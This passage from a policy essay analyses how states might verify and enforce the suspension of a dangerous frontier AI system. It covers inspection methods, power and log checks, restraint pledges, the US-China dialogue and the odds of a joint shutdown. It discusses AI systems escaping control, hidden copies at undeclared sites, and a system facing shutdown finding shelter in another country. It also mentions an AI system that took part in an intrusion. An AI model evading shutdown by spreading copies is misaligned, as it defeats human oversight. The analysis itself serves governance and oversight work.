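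Secret military work makes it harder to account for the building's power use. If the building draws 100 megawatts and A explains only 80 of them, the inspectors can't tell whether the other 20 are used for naval weather forecasting or for the suspended system. A could move its secret work to a separate building and show that no cable connects that building to the internet. That wouldn't prove that the system was off, but it would make another intrusion in B less likely.

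Logs are the most sensitive item, since they may reveal both military tasks and how the system works. Instead of handing them over, A could let inspectors run agreed queries on them, such as whether any copy contacted specified addresses in B during June. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a possible AI inspector that would read everything on the site and report only a verdict. Much would depend on the choice of inspector. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to rely on an AI system that had taken part in it.

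Few of these methods are ready. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The approaches that rely on people are close to usable. The technical ones need much more engineering work, and until then a determined state could probably evade them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates of the time until simple physical checks are ready.

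| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence services | Large or hidden data centres | In use, though not under any AI treaty |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Secret projects, false declarations | Nearly ready, but depends on staff willing to talk |
| Counting chips by identifier | Missing chips | Feasible within a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
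| Joint monitoring of gates | Chips entering or leaving | Feasible within two years, with a precedent in nuclear arms control |
| Power meters and other sensors | Work that A has not declared | Proposal with unsolved technical problems |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether a declared task is the real one | Proposal, strongest versions need new hardware |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some features are on sale, but their use for treaties remains a proposal |
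| AI inspectors | A verdict without the secrets behind it | Speculative |

An early agreement might have to rely on the measures at the top of this table. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the Soviet Union long objected to inspectors on its soil, and the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show which model a data centre is running. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues against applying the counting and capping of arms control to AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons.

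That objection is weaker against a check on one suspended system than against a limit on a country's whole AI industry. Hidden copies are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a few copies of a finished model can run on far fewer. Managed access could show that A had stopped the system at the sites it declared. The requesting states would need spies or a whistleblower to learn about copies at undeclared sites.

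### Promises of restraint

A's fear of falling behind (D) depends partly on what it thinks its rival would do with a lead. If the rival could halve D from 40 to 20, A's threshold would drop from 3.7% to 2.1%.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which focuses on the United States, examines how a country might make such a promise believable. Restraint here means a commitment never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and the country could still develop AI. The paper describes two kinds of measure. A *costly signal* is one that the country would suffer for faking or going back on, such as a public pledge that would ruin its reputation if it broke it. A *foreclosure guarantee* makes the threatening act very difficult or impossible. The options it considers include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour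 and placing legal limits on presidential war powers.

Two problems make these promises hard to believe. Powerful AI might bring such large gains that a country would sacrifice its reputation for them, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the lead. And even a sincere president can't bind a successor. Patell and Guest think complete reassurance is probably impossible if the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. A real rival would be less certain of both, so a modest promise might be enough to keep it from starting a war.

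A promise that is enough to dissuade a government from attacking may not persuade it to suspend its best AI system, because it would probably want more before giving up its own lead.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each prepare to withstand an attack anyway. The promise might ease A's fear that inspectors would be scouting for an attack. But the preparations he lists include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it much harder to confirm that a system was off.

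### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to host a misaligned AI system, began setting up a way to discuss such problems in 2026. After Trump's summit with Xi in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a direct channel for incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

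If an agent in a Chinese data centre broke into an American hospital, Washington could use the channel to send its records to Beijing at once. That might raise Beijing's estimate of p while there was still time to act, and a private message would let Beijing stop the system without appearing to obey Washington. But the announcement doesn't oblige the recipient to answer, investigate or switch anything off, and it doesn't give Australia or Britain access to the channel.

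In November the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, nobody can say what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved". Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

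Even a precise version of the understanding would cover only part of the danger, because a rule that a human must approve an attack restrains officers who would otherwise delegate that decision, but not an AI system that has escaped their control. The understanding might still lower q a little if it made each side think the other capable of restraint. It goes further than what the two governments had agreed a year earlier about AI in conventional war, but it does not address whether either would admit an inspector.

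### Opposition at home

Domestic opposition works like foreign pressure, except that the country's leaders bear the consequences themselves. A president who ignores a protest from the Australian government may take a lost vote in Congress more seriously.

Some American politicians already want much more than a suspension. On 22 November Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay warning that people could hardly expect to control a system a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though she is only one member of a large legislature. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, had signed a statement demanding a similar ban. Their signatures show that they feel strongly, but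 not how the country would vote.

Concern about competition with China can defeat domestic efforts to restrict AI. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists had apparently reversed a push for regulation in Congress by warning that strict safety rules would help China. They add that the Chinese government also seems to have retreated from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. Legislators in both countries could become more willing to stop a system if they believed the other country would stop too, in which case foreign limits and domestic opposition would reinforce each other.

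Courts need a law to apply, as Judge Brown had in the xAI case. Congress could create a right to sue over dangerous AI systems, or require developers to disclose serious incidents, which would also give the requesting states better evidence.

Britain regained its testers' access in October without any of this, but it asked for much less. In China, a warning from scientists whom the Party trusts, or an intrusion into the Party's own records, would probably matter more than courts or public protest.

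### One refusal in a joint shutdown

Suppose that five states each host a suspect system, and that each would comply with a joint shutdown with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Even if each government will probably accept a plan, there is still about a 41% chance that at least one will refuse. That chance would be 19% with two hosts and 65% with ten.

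Governments don't decide independently. If all five relied on the same investigation, and either all accepted it or all rejected it, the chance of full compliance would rise to 90%, but the chance that nobody stopped would also rise, from one in 100,000 to 10%. It therefore matters a great deal that the shared evidence is sound.

One government's refusal to shut down its system can also lead others to refuse, because a government that would stop alongside its rivals may keep its own system running if it expects one of them to continue. A single refusal could therefore leave all five systems running.

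Conditional promises address a government's fear of being the only one to shut down its AI system. Each host government promises to shut down on a fixed day if the others do, and inspectors confirm that all of them have. But this gives every host a veto, including any that joined only to extract concessions. If two of five hosts are so far behind that nobody fears being overtaken by them, the promises could instead take effect when the leading three agree.

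Whether one state's refusal defeats the plan depends on the danger. If five states run unrelated systems, each with a 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.6%. Shutting down four of them lowers it to 2%, so an incomplete shutdown still removes most of the risk. If the states run copies of the same system, the copies would probably fail in the same way, and one holdout could preserve nearly all of the danger. Scher and colleagues insist on including every country because they think a single failure anywhere would be catastrophic with superintelligence.

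Governments find it harder to act together when each depends on a different system. If B asks A to switch off its system while B's own keeps running, A will notice that B would gain. An equal exchange is hard to arrange because one system may guide an army while another mostly writes software. The governments may also disagree about the facts, since each is likely to ask its own developer or AI system to judge the evidence against the others. A system facing shutdown in A might find protection in C, which would gain a valuable asset by accepting a copy. The requesting states would then have to persuade both A and C, and C would have little interest in helping A.

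All this is easier when there are only a few hosts. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to secure something that benefits all their members, partly because each member gets a noticeable share. Two or three hosts can also watch one another closely, and each knows that its own refusal would end the deal. But if the hosts are the United States and China, neither is strong enough to force the other to comply.

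The number of countries able to train frontier systems may not stay small. Training one now takes thousands of expensive chips that few countries can obtain, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the most their draft would allow, would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then build one without telling the inspectors, unless the coalition lowered its limits or slowed the research.
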